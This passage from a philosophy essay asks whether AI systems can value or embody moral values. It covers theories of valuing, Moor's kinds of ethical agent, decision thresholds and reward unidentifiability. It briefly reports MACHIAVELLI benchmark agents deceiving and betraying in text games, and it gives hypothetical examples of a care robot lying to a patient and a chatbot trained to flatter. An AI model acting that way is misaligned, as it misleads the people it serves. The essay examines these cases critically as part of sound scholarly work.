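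Another of Frankfurt's examples is a problem for Lewis's view that valuing something is desiring to desire it. A man who is curious about addiction may want to crave heroin just to know what the craving is like, and on Lewis's view he would then value heroin. A defender of Lewis can reply that the man wants the craving only for what it would teach him, whereas valuing heroin requires wanting the desire for its own sake. This is a fair reply, but it distinguishes the addict from the curious man by why each wants a desire, which moves the account closer to Watson's point about sources.

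### Scheffler on feelings and reasons

Samuel Scheffler thinks that valuing combines several attitudes. As Kubala sets out the account, a person values something for its own sake only if she meets four conditions:

1. She believes that it is good, valuable or worthy.
2. She is liable to feel various emotions about it, depending on the circumstances.
3. She tends to experience these emotions as merited.
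4. She tends to treat considerations about it as reasons for action when she is deciding what to do.

In Scheffler's example, someone who values going to the opera believes that it is worthwhile, is ecstatic at the end of *Götterdämmerung* and is disappointed when bad weather cancels a performance. She isn't embarrassed by these feelings, and she gives opera some priority when she plans her week.

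Kubala accepts the last three conditions but rejects the first. He imagines Rafael, who thinks professional sport is a waste of time and pays athletes too much. During the 2008 European Cup, Rafael is living in Munich and gets caught up in the excitement. He makes time for matches, is frustrated when Spain scores against Germany in the final, and thinks his frustration is entirely appropriate. He still says no when asked whether following football is worthwhile. He may value only the excitement of the tournament, but this explanation looks weak if he keeps watching matches afterwards.

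The case is convincing for football but harder to make for a moral value. If a man resented lies, thought his resentment justified and treated honesty as a reason to speak up, but insisted that honesty had no value at all, we would probably conclude that he was confused about his own beliefs. Kubala's examples are what he calls guilty pleasures, such as trashy television, which people can think worthless without feeling they ought to give them up.

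### Schwartz on ordered standards

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz wanted to compare the values of people in many countries. In the theory he published in 1992 and later developed, values are beliefs about desirable goals that are tied to emotion and motivate action. They apply across situations, unlike a rule about one kind of occasion, and people use them as standards for judging actions, policies, people and events. Each person also ranks her values by importance, and this ranking guides her when they conflict.

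Suppose a clerk covers up a friend's mistake, and two colleagues hear about it. Both care about honesty and loyalty, but one ranks honesty higher and the other loyalty. The first will probably think the cover-up wrong, trust the clerk less and welcome an inquiry, while the second may admire him and resent the inquiry. Each colleague's ranking explains how they judge an action, a person and an event.

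Since people cannot compare two values in the abstract, Schwartz's ordering is best read as showing which value a person usually puts first when values conflict. Some of his values, such as power and pleasure, are not moral ones, and he describes people's standards without endorsing them.

### What weakness of will reveals

People show weakness of will when they act against their own judgement of what would be best. Suppose the nurse concludes that she ought to tell the patient but stays silent because she is afraid of losing her job. Her conduct alone suggests that she doesn't value honesty, or values it less than her job. But if she is ashamed, thinks she deserves to be, and wishes she were braver, all the accounts allow that she values honesty.

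The accounts disagree if she is burnt out. Suppose she still believes she ought to tell the patient, but feels nothing about it and has no wish to feel more. On Watson's original account, she may still value honesty, because burnout is a poor condition for testing what moves her. On Lewis's account, she does not value it, at least for now, because she has no desire to desire honesty. On Scheffler's account, the answer depends on whether she has merely stopped feeling guilt or has lost the disposition to feel it. Schwartz would presumably look at how she judges other cases before concluding anything from this one.

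An agent that always takes its highest-scoring action cannot be weak-willed, because it has no judgement of what is best apart from the score that moves it. Watson mentions two kinds of being whose motives also come from a single source. God, as traditionally conceived, is moved only by his judgement of what is good, and animals, as we normally think of them, are moved only by appetite and perhaps passion. Watson says that animals have no values in his sense. A reinforcement learning agent with one reward function could be compared to either, and naming the function "honesty" does not show which comparison is right.

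### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

Machine ethics has its own way of classifying agents, which starts from what a machine does and how it does it. Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, distinguishes the following kinds:

| Kind | What makes it one | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical impact agent | Its actions have ethical consequences, intended or not | A watch that helps its owner keep appointments |
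| Implicit ethical agent | Its designers built ethical considerations into it | A warning device in an aircraft |
| Explicit ethical agent | It identifies and processes ethical information, and works out what to do | The robots in Isaac Asimov's stories |
| Full ethical agent | It also has consciousness, intentionality and free will | A normal adult human |

Intentionality here means that an agent's thoughts are about things. Moor's kinds of ethical agent also have unethical versions. For example, a computer that a virus causes to send spam is an implicit unethical agent, with what Moor calls a built-in vice.

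A cash machine is an implicit ethical agent. It dispenses the right amount of money and shows the right balance, so it acts in line with honesty. But it has no representation of honesty and only follows instructions about accounts and banknotes. An explicit agent would act *from* ethical principles and not merely according to them. Moor thinks machine ethics should aim for explicit agents, since implicit agents are too limited and full ethical agents may never exist.

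Cave, Nyrup and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics* that "ethical" means different things for implicit and explicit ethical agents. An implicit ethical agent behaves acceptably, and its opposite is an immoral machine, such as a cash machine that steals bank details. An explicit ethical agent reasons about ethics, and its opposite is an amoral machine, such as a car that has seat belts but cannot work out whether it should have them. A machine could therefore be ethical in one sense but not the other, for example if it reasoned about honesty but still lied.

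They also treat ethical reasoning as a matter of degree. A machine might estimate patients' blood sugar from video and offer them insulin when their blood sugar reaches a set level. It solves a hard factual problem, but its ethical problem is trivial because someone else has already chosen the rule. A healthcare robot that infers from examples when protecting a patient's health should override her autonomy solves a much harder ethical problem. Treating ethical reasoning as a matter of degree seems better than drawing a sharp line between implicit and explicit agents, but both machines could do their work without caring about patients.

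### Swoboda and Lauwaert's argument

Many philosophers have held that technology is value-neutral, which means that values enter only when people use it. Joseph Pitt defended this neutrality thesis in 2014. A racist architect may design a bridge to keep black people out, but on Pitt's view the racism belongs to the architect, because the bridge makes no decisions. Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, turn Pitt's own account of values against him. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

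1. A value is an endorsement of a preferred state of affairs that motivates action. This is Pitt's definition.
2. An artificial agent has a goal, which represents a state of affairs that it prefers. It ranks the available options and acts on the ranking to bring that state about, as the program AlphaGo picks moves in order to win at Go.
3. Engineers can give an agent a model of morality that ranks options by a moral value. A model of honesty would rank putting a book back on the shelf above smuggling it out of the shop.
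4. If the model leads the agent to choose reliably in line with that value, then the agent embodies the value.
5. So artificial agents can embody moral values, and the neutrality thesis is false.

The third premise excludes the cash machine, which has no model of honesty. Swoboda and Lauwaert think a machine only needs to be able to "do ethics" in the way it can play chess. They do not claim that artificial agents are full ethical agents in Moor's sense.

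They also say that if the neutrality thesis were true, aligning AI with human values would be conceptually impossible. This seems too strong. If aligning a system just means getting it to behave acceptably, engineers could succeed even if no machine could embody a value, as they did with the cash machine.

Their argument uses two tests. They say that nobody thinks values are literally inside an object, and that a technology is laden with a value if its design gives us good reason to expect effects in line with that value. A cash machine passes this first test for honesty. If the test is right, ordinary machines already refute the neutrality thesis, and decision-making is unnecessary. The second test also requires an agent to have an explicit model of the value. If that is right, we need a reason to think that adding the model turns good behaviour into embodied values.

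Pitt could dispute the second premise. AlphaGo ranks moves and acts on the ranking, but endorsing a state of affairs seems to involve more than pursuing it. The squash player could rank the places to hit his opponent and choose the most painful, and he still wouldn't endorse the result. Pitt could add that when engineers train an agent to avoid stealing, the endorsement is theirs. Swoboda and Lauwaert can answer that the agent, unlike a bridge, makes its own choices in situations its designers never considered. That difference is important, but it doesn't show that the agent endorses anything, only that its designers didn't make each decision.

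### The evidence from text games

Swoboda and Lauwaert support their argument with results that Alexander Pan and colleagues published in 2023. Pan's group built the MACHIAVELLI benchmark from 134 text games in which a player reads a scene and chooses what to do next. In one scene, a masked hunter has been holding the player at gunpoint and turns to face a newcomer. The player can shoot the hunter, grab his rifle or kick his legs away. The researchers labelled scenes and actions for deception, killing, stealing and ten other kinds of wrongdoing.

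One agent used reinforcement learning to collect as many of the games' achievements as it could. The researchers then gave a similar agent an "artificial conscience", a language model trained on the everyday moral judgements in the ETHICS dataset. This model scores each possible action for immorality. A higher score lowers the agent's estimate of the action's reward, so the agent is less likely to choose it. The other agents used the language model GPT-4, either with no moral instructions or with instructions to be altruistic and not to lie, steal or harm others.

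| Agent | Compared with the same agent without moral guidance |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with an artificial conscience | Better on ten kinds of wrongdoing, worse on deception, betrayal and trespassing |
| GPT-4 with an ethical prompt | Slightly worse on deception, better on all the others |

A third version of the GPT-4 agent, which the researchers also told not to care about achievements, behaved best overall. Some achievements reward immoral conduct, including one called "Kill a Wish", which requires the player to be very mean to a child.

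Moral guidance changed what these agents did, mostly for the better. But Swoboda and Lauwaert claim that agents can reliably uphold values such as honesty, and deception is the one category in which both kinds of guidance made matters worse. They suggest that ETHICS does not clearly label white lies and lies by omission as wrong, while the benchmark counts both as deception. They also suggest that betrayal may sometimes have been the more ethical choice. They could not check either explanation because they had no access to the data. A gap in ETHICS also would not explain why the prompt made matters worse on deception.

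Even where an agent improved, it only behaved better than a version with no moral guidance, which is a low standard. The agents date from 2023, so the figures may be a poor guide to current systems.

The conscience subtracts a penalty from the expected reward, so unless the penalty is very large, a valuable enough achievement can outweigh it. By contrast, the honest customer in Swoboda and Lauwaert's example does not become more willing to steal the book as its price rises.

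The ethical prompt raises a different problem, because GPT-4 would probably have played a villain in many of these games if the researchers had asked it to. Watson says that a person can reject some of her values only from the standpoint of others that she still holds. If one paragraph of instructions can replace all the values that an agent acts on, the agent is more naturally described as following the instructions than as holding the values. Training might leave a model with some commitments that no prompt can remove, but the experiment did not test for them.

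### Whether ranking is enough

The accounts of valuing differ over what the reinforcement learning agent with the artificial conscience lacks:

| Account | What valuing takes | What the agent has |
|---|---|---|
| Watson | A judgement about what is worthwhile that one would defend on reflection | Scores that it cannot defend |
| Lewis | A desire to desire the thing | No preferences about its own rewards |
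| Scheffler | A belief, merited emotions and a habit of treating the thing as a reason | At most something like the habit |
| Schwartz | Ordered standards, linked to feeling, for actions, people and events | One score for its own possible actions |

A language model may come closer to meeting some of these conditions. It can judge people and events as well as actions, and it can write a long defence of honesty. Moor thinks persuasive justifications would be the best evidence of a robot's ethical competence. But competence is different from holding a value, since a lawyer can defend a principle well without accepting it. Experiments are needed to find out whether a model's defence of honesty has anything to do with how it acts.

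Carissa Véliz argues that only beings that can feel can value anything. In "Moral Zombies" (2021), she compares algorithms to imaginary creatures that behave exactly like moral agents but have no experiences. She argues that one has to know what pain feels like to understand what it means to hurt someone. For an algorithm that feels nothing, a value is at most an item on a list with a number for its weight. She concludes that since an algorithm cannot value anything, it cannot act for moral reasons, and so it is neither autonomous nor accountable.

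Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders reached the opposite conclusion in "On the Morality of Artificial Agents" (2004), using a functional definition that does not mention feelings. Something is an agent if it interacts with its environment, can change its state without outside prompting and can adapt the rules that govern those changes. It is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. Floridi and Sanders separate accountability from responsibility, so people can hold a harmful program to account by modifying or deleting it, without blaming it.

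Floridi and Sanders disagree with Véliz about machines less than it seems. An email filter that learns from experience and deletes someone's job offer arguably meets Floridi and Sanders's definition of a moral agent, but nobody would say that it values anything. Their definition identifies which machines we should monitor and correct. Véliz is asking which beings can act for moral reasons, and a machine could meet their definition without being able to do that.

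Véliz's claim about pain needs some qualification. A person born unable to feel physical pain can presumably understand why it is wrong to hurt people, by drawing on grief, fear and what others say. So people do not need to have had the exact experience they spare others. But this does not show that a being with no feelings at all could understand it, which is the case that matters for Véliz's argument.

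Moor thinks feeling may be unnecessary. He points out that a chess program plays well without consciousness, and suggests that a robot could learn about human needs from a database and infer emotions it does not share. The comparison works for choosing well, since a care robot could choose kind answers without caring about its patients, just as a chess program can win without caring whether it wins. But if holding a value includes caring about it, as it does for Scheffler and Véliz, the comparison doesn't show that a robot could hold one, because the chess program doesn't care about anything.

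Understanding and answerability raise similar problems. Cave and colleagues distinguish between a weak and a strong sense of "intention". In the weak sense, a robot vacuum cleaner intends to clean the floor if it is useful to describe it that way. The strong sense requires understanding and perhaps consciousness. They report that many philosophers think the weak sense is not enough for important responsibilities. If a robot has lied to a patient, it can produce an apology and engineers can retrain it, but the patient may still want somebody to answer for the lie, and for now that has to be a person.

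## Whether an AI system must implicitly settle what is morally valuable

A care robot that lies to keep a patient calm puts her calm ahead of telling her the truth, though it may not value her calm or anything else. Such cases seem to support the claim that any AI system that acts or advises in moral situations must determine, at least implicitly, what is morally valuable. Whether the claim is true depends on what "determine" means and who must do the determining.

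### Finding out and fixing

"Determine" can mean either find out or fix. A laboratory determines a patient's blood group by testing her blood, while a hospital's rules determine which patient sees a doctor first. A system can act without finding out what is morally valuable, just as a person can. So the claim that it must implicitly determine what is morally valuable is plausible only if "determine" means fix. Even then, someone fixes only the standard behind the system's choices, not what is really valuable, so a company that trains a chatbot to flatter people does not make flattery good.

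People have made the claim in three strengths:

- The behaviour claim: the system's choices amount to a ranking in which some moral differences count for more than others, whether or not anybody intended this.
- The design claim: somebody who designed, trained or set up the system has fixed such a ranking, perhaps without noticing.
- The judgement claim: the system itself judges some options to be morally better than others.

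Anderson and Anderson, in *Machine Ethics*, describe a robot for which one of these claims may be true without the others. It does little more than set and give reminders. In a demonstration video, it asks a woman whether she has taken her medication, tells her to show it the empty pillbox and lectures her on how important the medication is. A relative watches over the internet, and nothing in the video suggests that the woman knows. The robot's behaviour puts her health ahead of her autonomy and privacy. The robot presumably made no judgement itself, and it is unclear whether anyone on the design team chose that ordering, since a programmer may only have wanted to check that the reminder had worked.

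The best-known early statement is close to the behaviour claim. Waldrop (1987), in *A Question of Responsibility*, wrote that any intelligent machine would have values and aims built into it, even if its programmers did not intend them. He concluded that people should think explicitly about what those values are, and suggested that this might require a theory and practice of machine ethics.

Allen, Wallach and Smit make the design claim in *Why Machine Ethics?* (2006), saying that, until recently, designers did not consider how they implicitly embedded values in their products. But they do not think that making engineers more aware of their assumptions is enough. Hundreds of engineers at different companies may contribute to one machine, so perhaps nobody can predict how the whole will respond to a new situation. They therefore want machines that can assess whether their own options are ethically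 acceptable. They treat the judgement claim as an aim rather than a description of existing machines, since they call the driverless trains of 2006 "ethically oblivious".

Susan Leigh Anderson makes a similar distinction. A designer can follow an ethical principle herself when she builds limits into a machine, or she can give the machine the principle, or a way of learning one, to guide its own behaviour. Machines of the first kind are what Moor calls implicit ethical agents, and with these only the designer makes ethical judgements.

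### The argument and four simple machines

None of these writers sets out a full argument that a system must settle what is valuable, but we can construct one:

1. In some situations, the options open to a system, including doing nothing, differ morally.
2. The system selects one of them.
3. Its selections follow a pattern, and the pattern treats some moral differences as weightier than others.
4. To treat some moral differences as weightier than others is to apply a standard of moral value.
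5. So a system that selects among options in such situations applies a standard of moral value.

Suppose a program assigns a hospital's last free bed. One patient could die tonight without it, and another is in pain but could safely wait. The first premise is true here, and it matters that the premise includes inaction, because a program that assigned the bed to nobody would leave both patients without one.

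A program that tosses a coin satisfies the first two premises but not the third, because it gives no difference between the patients more weight than any other. One could reply that it gives urgency no weight and everyone an equal chance, which some people consider fair. A hospital that chose a lottery for this reason would be applying a standard of fairness. But a program that picked patients at random because of a bug would behave the same way without anyone having applied a standard.

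A thermostat gives reason to doubt the second premise. In an old man's flat, turning the heating on and leaving it off can differ morally, since he could fall ill from the cold. The thermostat does one or the other without comparing them. If selecting only means producing different outputs for different inputs, the thermostat selects, and this loose sense is enough for the behaviour claim. The third premise still fails, because the thermostat responds to the temperature and would do the same in an empty warehouse. The choice of temperature setting is different, because a landlord who locks it at 14 degrees has put a lower bill ahead of his tenant's health.

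Suppose the program gives the bed to whichever patient will bring in more money. It follows this rule as strictly as any other, and the rule affects people's lives, but it is odd to call profit a standard of moral value. The fourth premise is ambiguous because "applying a standard of moral value" can mean either applying some standard to options that differ morally or applying a standard that is itself moral. The profit program does the first whenever it chooses a slightly richer patient over a dying one, but it doesn't do the second. The behaviour claim requires only the first, weaker reading. Anyone who concludes that the program has a view about morality, even a bad one, has switched to the second, stronger reading.

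A program that only follows prohibitions poses a different problem for the argument. Suppose it may not discharge a patient early to free a bed, and may not give the bed to someone who lied about her symptoms. It gives the bed to the first patient on the list whom these rules don't exclude. It sorts options into permitted and forbidden but does not rank the permitted ones from better to worse, so it has settled a deontic question and not an evaluative one. The argument's conclusion about value therefore seems to be false for this program.

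But the program also has to decide which cases the prohibitions cover. To follow a rule against giving beds to liars, it has to settle how likely it must be that a patient lied before the rule applies. The rule will never apply if the program requires certainty, and many honest patients will lose their beds if a slight suspicion is enough. The program has to weigh these mistakes against each other before it can follow the rule, and the rule doesn't specify how.

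### Rudner on accepting a hypothesis

The philosopher Richard Rudner noticed the same gap in science. It was already common to say that scientists make value judgements when they choose what to study, or because they are human and have biases. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, thought these arguments weak. One can answer that choosing a problem comes before the science begins, and that a good scientist keeps her biases out of her work. He argued instead that value judgements are part of the scientific method itself:

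1. Scientists, as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. So a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad it would be, morally, to be mistaken.
5. So scientists, as scientists, make value judgements.

Rudner compared two hypotheses from industrial quality control: that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, and that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles is not defective. We would want to be much surer of the first, because a mistake could kill people. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had required themselves to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in those terms.

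Statisticians make such decisions whenever they choose a significance level. Rudner explains that a scientist who uses the 5 per cent level is willing to accept a hypothesis mistakenly one time in twenty. According to a statistics textbook he quotes, there is "nothing sacred" about the usual levels, which became established without rigid theoretical justification.

He meant that a full account of what accepting a hypothesis involves has to include a value judgement. Whether every scientist consciously makes one is a separate question, for psychologists and sociologists. So if his argument works for a program, it shows only that the program's acceptance of a hypothesis depends on some weighing of errors, not that the program, or even its programmer, ever thought about those errors.

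### Deriving the threshold

If a system has a probability to work with, it can weigh its possible errors exactly. Suppose a screening system reads reports about families and decides whether to refer each family to a social worker. It can raise a false alarm, by referring a family whose child is safe, or make a miss, by failing to refer a family whose child is in danger. Let p be the probability that the child is in danger.

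1. If the screen refers the family, it makes a mistake only if the child is safe. The expected cost is (1 − p) × c(false alarm).
2. If it does not refer the family, it makes a mistake only if the child is in danger. The expected cost is p × c(miss).
3. Referring has the lower expected cost when (1 − p) × c(false alarm) < p × c(miss).
4. Rearranging this gives p > c(false alarm) / (c(false alarm) + c(miss)).

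So the screen should refer a family when the probability exceeds the fraction on the right, and at that probability both choices are equally bad. We can also work out the ratio from the threshold. If the screen refers families at 0.2, then c(miss) / c(false alarm) = 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, which implies that a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm. Suppose 100 families all score exactly 0.2. Referring them all causes 80 false alarms, and referring none causes 20 misses. These are equally bad only if each miss is as bad as four false alarms.

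| The screen refers families at | A miss counts as much as |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 false alarms |
| 0.1 | 9 false alarms |
| 0.2 | 4 false alarms |
| 0.5 | 1 false alarm |
| 0.8 | a quarter of a false alarm |

No threshold avoids the trade-off. A screen that refers nobody treats every miss as costing nothing, or every false alarm as infinitely bad.

Some researchers choose the ratio openly. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) studies a program that can keep a deceased donor's kidney in the usual sequence of offers to patients or take it out. The researchers give a weight of 1 to wrongly keeping a kidney in the sequence and β to wrongly taking it out, which makes the threshold 1/(1 + β). They report results for β = 0.5, where the threshold is 2/3, and test values from 0.1 to 9. Readers who weigh the two mistakes differently can look up the results for another β.

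This seems to be unusual. According to *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025), Pauker and Kassirer derived the best threshold for medical treatment in 1975, but people who set thresholds in practice have generally not used their result. Machine learning researchers typically use 0.5, which the paper calls a convention. That threshold makes sense if the two errors are equally bad and the prediction model is correctly specified, but hardly anybody would say the two errors are equally bad in a child-protection screen.

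Two people can accept the same data and the same model and still have good reasons to want different thresholds. *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019) describes Kraemer and colleagues' example of a program that looks for infected cells in medical images. A threshold chosen to reduce misses means fewer ill patients go home believing they are well, while one chosen to reduce false alarms spares more healthy patients an unnecessary operation and its side effects. Kraemer and colleagues conclude that people with different values may rationally design such a program differently.

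### What the threshold assumes

The figure of four depends on three assumptions, and each can fail in ordinary ways.

The probabilities have to be calibrated, so that one in five of the families who score 0.2 has a child in danger. Suppose the screen overestimates the risk and the true figure is one in ten. At the threshold it then raises nine false alarms for each miss it prevents, so it in effect weights a miss nine times as heavily as a false alarm. The designers may have intended a weight of four and believe they got it. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a research review, finds similar gaps between the values that developers intend, those a system embodies and those it realises in use.

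The formula also assumes that no harm remains after a correct decision. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) points out that the best threshold depends on how we value all four possible outcomes, including the two in which the decision is correct. Suppose a social worker's visit protects only half of the children who are in danger. A correct referral leaves half the expected harm in place, so a threshold of 0.2 makes sense only if a miss is eight times as bad as a false alarm. The formula compares two differences in harm. One is how much worse it is to refer a safe family than to leave it alone, and the other is how much worse it is to leave an endangered child alone than to refer the family.

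Some drawbacks of correct decisions may be violations of rights rather than harms. *Fairness in machine learning* suggests that when judges detain defendants before trial, they may violate the rights even of those defendants about whom the prediction was correct. Someone who believes in such a strict right may refuse to put it into the formula, because she thinks no number of prevented crimes would make up for violating it.

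Finally, we can infer the ratio from the threshold only if somebody chose the threshold to minimise the total harm from misses and false alarms. A child-protection agency might instead use 0.2 because it produces about 500 referrals a month and the agency can visit only 500 families. If it hired more social workers, it would lower the threshold, even if nobody's opinion about misses and false alarms had changed. The threshold is then evidence of the agency's budget. The choice may still reflect values, since somebody decided how many social workers to pay for, but we can't infer from the threshold that the agency considers a miss four times as bad as a false alarm.

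Choosing which data a system uses can also be a moral choice, made before the system calculates any probability. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of software that predicts where crimes will happen so that the police can go there. If the software uses the types and locations of past crimes, it will pick out certain areas, but if it also uses the money lost in each crime, it will mainly pick out business districts and financial centres. Deciding whether to count money means deciding what makes a crime matter, and an observer who studied only the threshold would miss that decision.

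### Reporting the probability instead

One objection to Rudner is that a scientist need not accept any hypothesis. She can work out how probable it is and let others decide whether that is probable enough. Similarly, the screen could print "0.2" next to each family's name and leave the decision to a social worker.

Rudner replied that determining that a probability is p means accepting the hypothesis that it is p, and his opponents had already conceded that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement. But a scientist can be fairly confident of something without also accepting a second hypothesis about how confident she is. Similarly, a program can output "0.2" without applying another threshold to decide whether the evidence for 0.2 is strong enough.

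Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers. Part of her case concerns the form in which advisers must report their results. This concern plausibly applies to the screen, because a busy social worker may want "high", "medium" or "low" rather than a number. The designer then has to choose two thresholds instead of one, and a family just below "high" may wait weeks for a visit.

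Even when a system outputs only a number, that number depends on earlier choices about errors. *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders* (2021) applies Rudner's argument to training data. Different training sets lead to different kinds of error, and a developer can't determine from accuracy alone how much each kind matters. If a developer trains the screen mostly on reports from poor districts, it may be well calibrated there and badly wrong elsewhere, and somebody has to decide whether that is acceptable.

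### The same behaviour with different values

The main objection to all this is that behaviour does not reveal values. Researchers met this problem when they tried to infer an agent's reward function from what it does, as the designers of the ghost-avoiding Pac-Man did. A large set of reward functions may all make the observed behaviour optimal, a problem Ng and Russell called degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000).

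In the extreme case, the reward is zero for everything. Every policy then has the same total reward, so every policy is optimal, including the one the agent follows. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that no single experiment can therefore rule out a constant reward. On this view, a program that always gives the bed to the most urgent patient might have a reward under which no outcome is better than any other.

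This example is less worrying than it looks. A reward of zero fits the program's behaviour but doesn't explain it, because it would equally fit giving the bed to the healthiest patient. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a more technical reply. Researchers often model an agent as choosing better actions more often than worse ones, but not always. Such an agent would not favour any option if its reward were constant, so if it gives the bed to the urgent patient nine times out of ten, we can rule out a constant reward.

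But this reply assumes that we know how the agent turns its rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens if we don't. They call whatever turns a reward function into behaviour a planner, and write p(R) = π when planner p, given reward R, produces policy π. An observer sees only π. A man who loses a chess game in four moves may be a beginner trying to win or an expert trying to lose, and the moves can be the same.

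They show how general the problem is with a simple construction. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that does with a reward whatever p would do with its negative:

1. By definition, (−p)(R) = p(−R) for every reward R.
2. So (−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R).
3. So planner p with reward R behaves exactly like planner −p with reward −R.

A program that perfectly maximises a reward acts exactly like one that perfectly minimises the opposite reward. For example, a program that is perfect at keeping patients alive acts exactly like one that is rewarded for patients' deaths and is perfectly bad at earning that reward. Watching the program in more hospitals wouldn't show which of the two it is, because both would act alike there too. In fact, any reward function fits any behaviour, because the planner, which turns a reward into a policy, could ignore the reward and always produce the same policy.

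Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not work either. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of it. The explanation with the two minus signs is only slightly longer than the sensible one. Some silly explanations may be shorter, such as a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does, together with a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. A sensible explanation of human behaviour has to describe people's mistakes in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and a full explanation would have to include by how much and for which goods.

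These results depend on using a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the sensible explanation was a single symbol. The claim that sensible explanations are more complex than silly ones is a conjecture, supported by examples but not proved. The main point doesn't depend on it, because the explanation with the reversed signs is about as simple as the sensible one.

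People still work out what others want, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share "normative assumptions" that they did not get from observation alone. These are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker similarly thought that somebody has to supply a normative premise for systems that learn values by imitating people.

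### Looking inside the machine

An engineer has an advantage over someone watching a stranger play chess, because she can often read the program. If the bed program contains a line that maximises expected survival, she can reject the explanation with the reversed signs. She can learn less this way about a language model. Its developers know how they trained it, but it contains no line that states its aims.

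A reward function can be misleading even when we can read it. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out which changes to a reward function leave various kinds of behaviour the same. One such change, already known, is potential shaping. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. This never changes which policies are optimal.

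Suppose the designer of a care robot sets Φ to −10 when the patient is distressed and to 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.9. The robot loses 9 points when a calm patient becomes distressed and gains 10 when she calms down again. Although these numbers seem to teach the robot to care about distress, they don't change how it would treat her if it followed the best policy. If she calms down at the next step, the gain is discounted to 0.9 × 10 = 9, which cancels the loss. If she stays distressed for longer, the robot gains 1 point at each step until she recovers, and the discounted total is still zero.

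Differences like this are harmless as long as the behaviour is the same. Skalse and colleagues say that there is no need to identify a reward function exactly if every candidate leads to the same outcome in the intended use. But Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, point out that rewards that explain the same demonstrations may lead to different behaviour in a new environment. For example, if insurers pay hospitals most for the most urgent cases, a program that ranks patients by how much the hospital will be paid will produce the same ranking as one that ranks them by need. The difference will appear only when the insurers change what they pay, and by then the hospital may have used the program for years.

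### Which claims survive

The behaviour claim holds if it is about what a system's choices commit its defenders to, and not about the system's hidden reward. Anyone who defends a threshold of 0.2 as the best balance between misses and false alarms has to accept that a miss is about four times as bad as a false alarm, assuming that the probabilities are calibrated and correct decisions do no harm. We can't infer from the threshold that anybody actually thinks this. The reversed signs don't affect the argument, because a parent who complains about a referral is asking whether the agency can justify it, and a hidden reward would not justify it.

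On this reading, the claim applies even to the coin-tossing program, whose owner would have to explain why urgency should make no difference. But the choices need not add up to one complete ranking. If a system obeys prohibitions and then picks arbitrarily among the remaining options, its owner is committed only to the view that those options are permitted, and to some view about how certain the system must be before a prohibition applies.

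The design claim is often but not always true. The kidney researchers fixed a ratio and said so. A developer who leaves the threshold at 0.5 because that was her software's default has not weighed the two errors, and saying that she secretly decided they were equal would be misleading. She could have decided and did not, which may be worse. In a large system built by hundreds of people, nobody may have chosen the overall trade-off or even known about it. The Royal Academy of Engineering, which Anderson and Anderson quote on smart homes, did not want programmers to be left to decide ethical issues "either implicitly or explicitly". Its warning should probably also cover issues that nobody decides.

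The judgement claim does not follow from the argument, because on the weaker reading of the fourth premise, every premise can be true of a program that sorts patients by a single number. Allen once drove from Texas to California without using a particular credit card. When he tried to buy fuel with it near the coast, the card company's computer flagged the purchase as suspicious. He had to phone the company, where an employee listened to his story and removed the flag. The flag was in effect a trade-off between the risk of theft and the inconvenience to an honest customer, but only the employee could consider whether that trade-off was reasonable in his case.

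Some researchers go further and deny that any current system makes moral judgements of its own. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that AI systems have "acquired preferences" and not inherent values. On this view, they can imitate human value judgements very accurately and take on the values of their designers or users, but they have no value system of their own from which to choose their goals. The origin of a preference seems to be weak evidence about whether a system can judge, though, because people acquire many of their moral values from parents and teachers, and we don't usually conclude that they cannot judge for themselves. A better reason for doubt is that the argument from selection would hold whether or not the system judged anything. To support the claim that a system makes moral judgements, one would need evidence that its assessment of its options as better or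 worse guides what it does.

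## Whether the system can leave the question to people

A developer who accepts that her system's choices will commit her to some moral standard may still not want that standard to be her own. She could have the system combine people's moral views, ask someone when it is unsure, divide its confidence among several moral theories, or present the considerations and let the user decide.

### Adding up people's judgements

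Seth Baum's *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) examines the idea that an AI system should act on society's aggregate ethical views. In one well-known version, Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", a superintelligent system works out what people would want if they were as smart as it is. In another, "bottom-up" ethics, a machine learns from the people it deals with, much as a child does.

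The main argument for this view is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, so programmers have no right to impose their own ethics on everyone else. Some supporters also say that crowds tend to be wiser than individuals. Baum notices a tension between these arguments, because calling a crowd's answers better requires a standard that can't come from the crowd.

His main objection is that society has no single aggregate view for a system to find. The result depends on three choices that a designer has to make first:

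- Standing: whose views count?
- Measurement: how does the system find out what those views are?
- Aggregation: how does it combine them?

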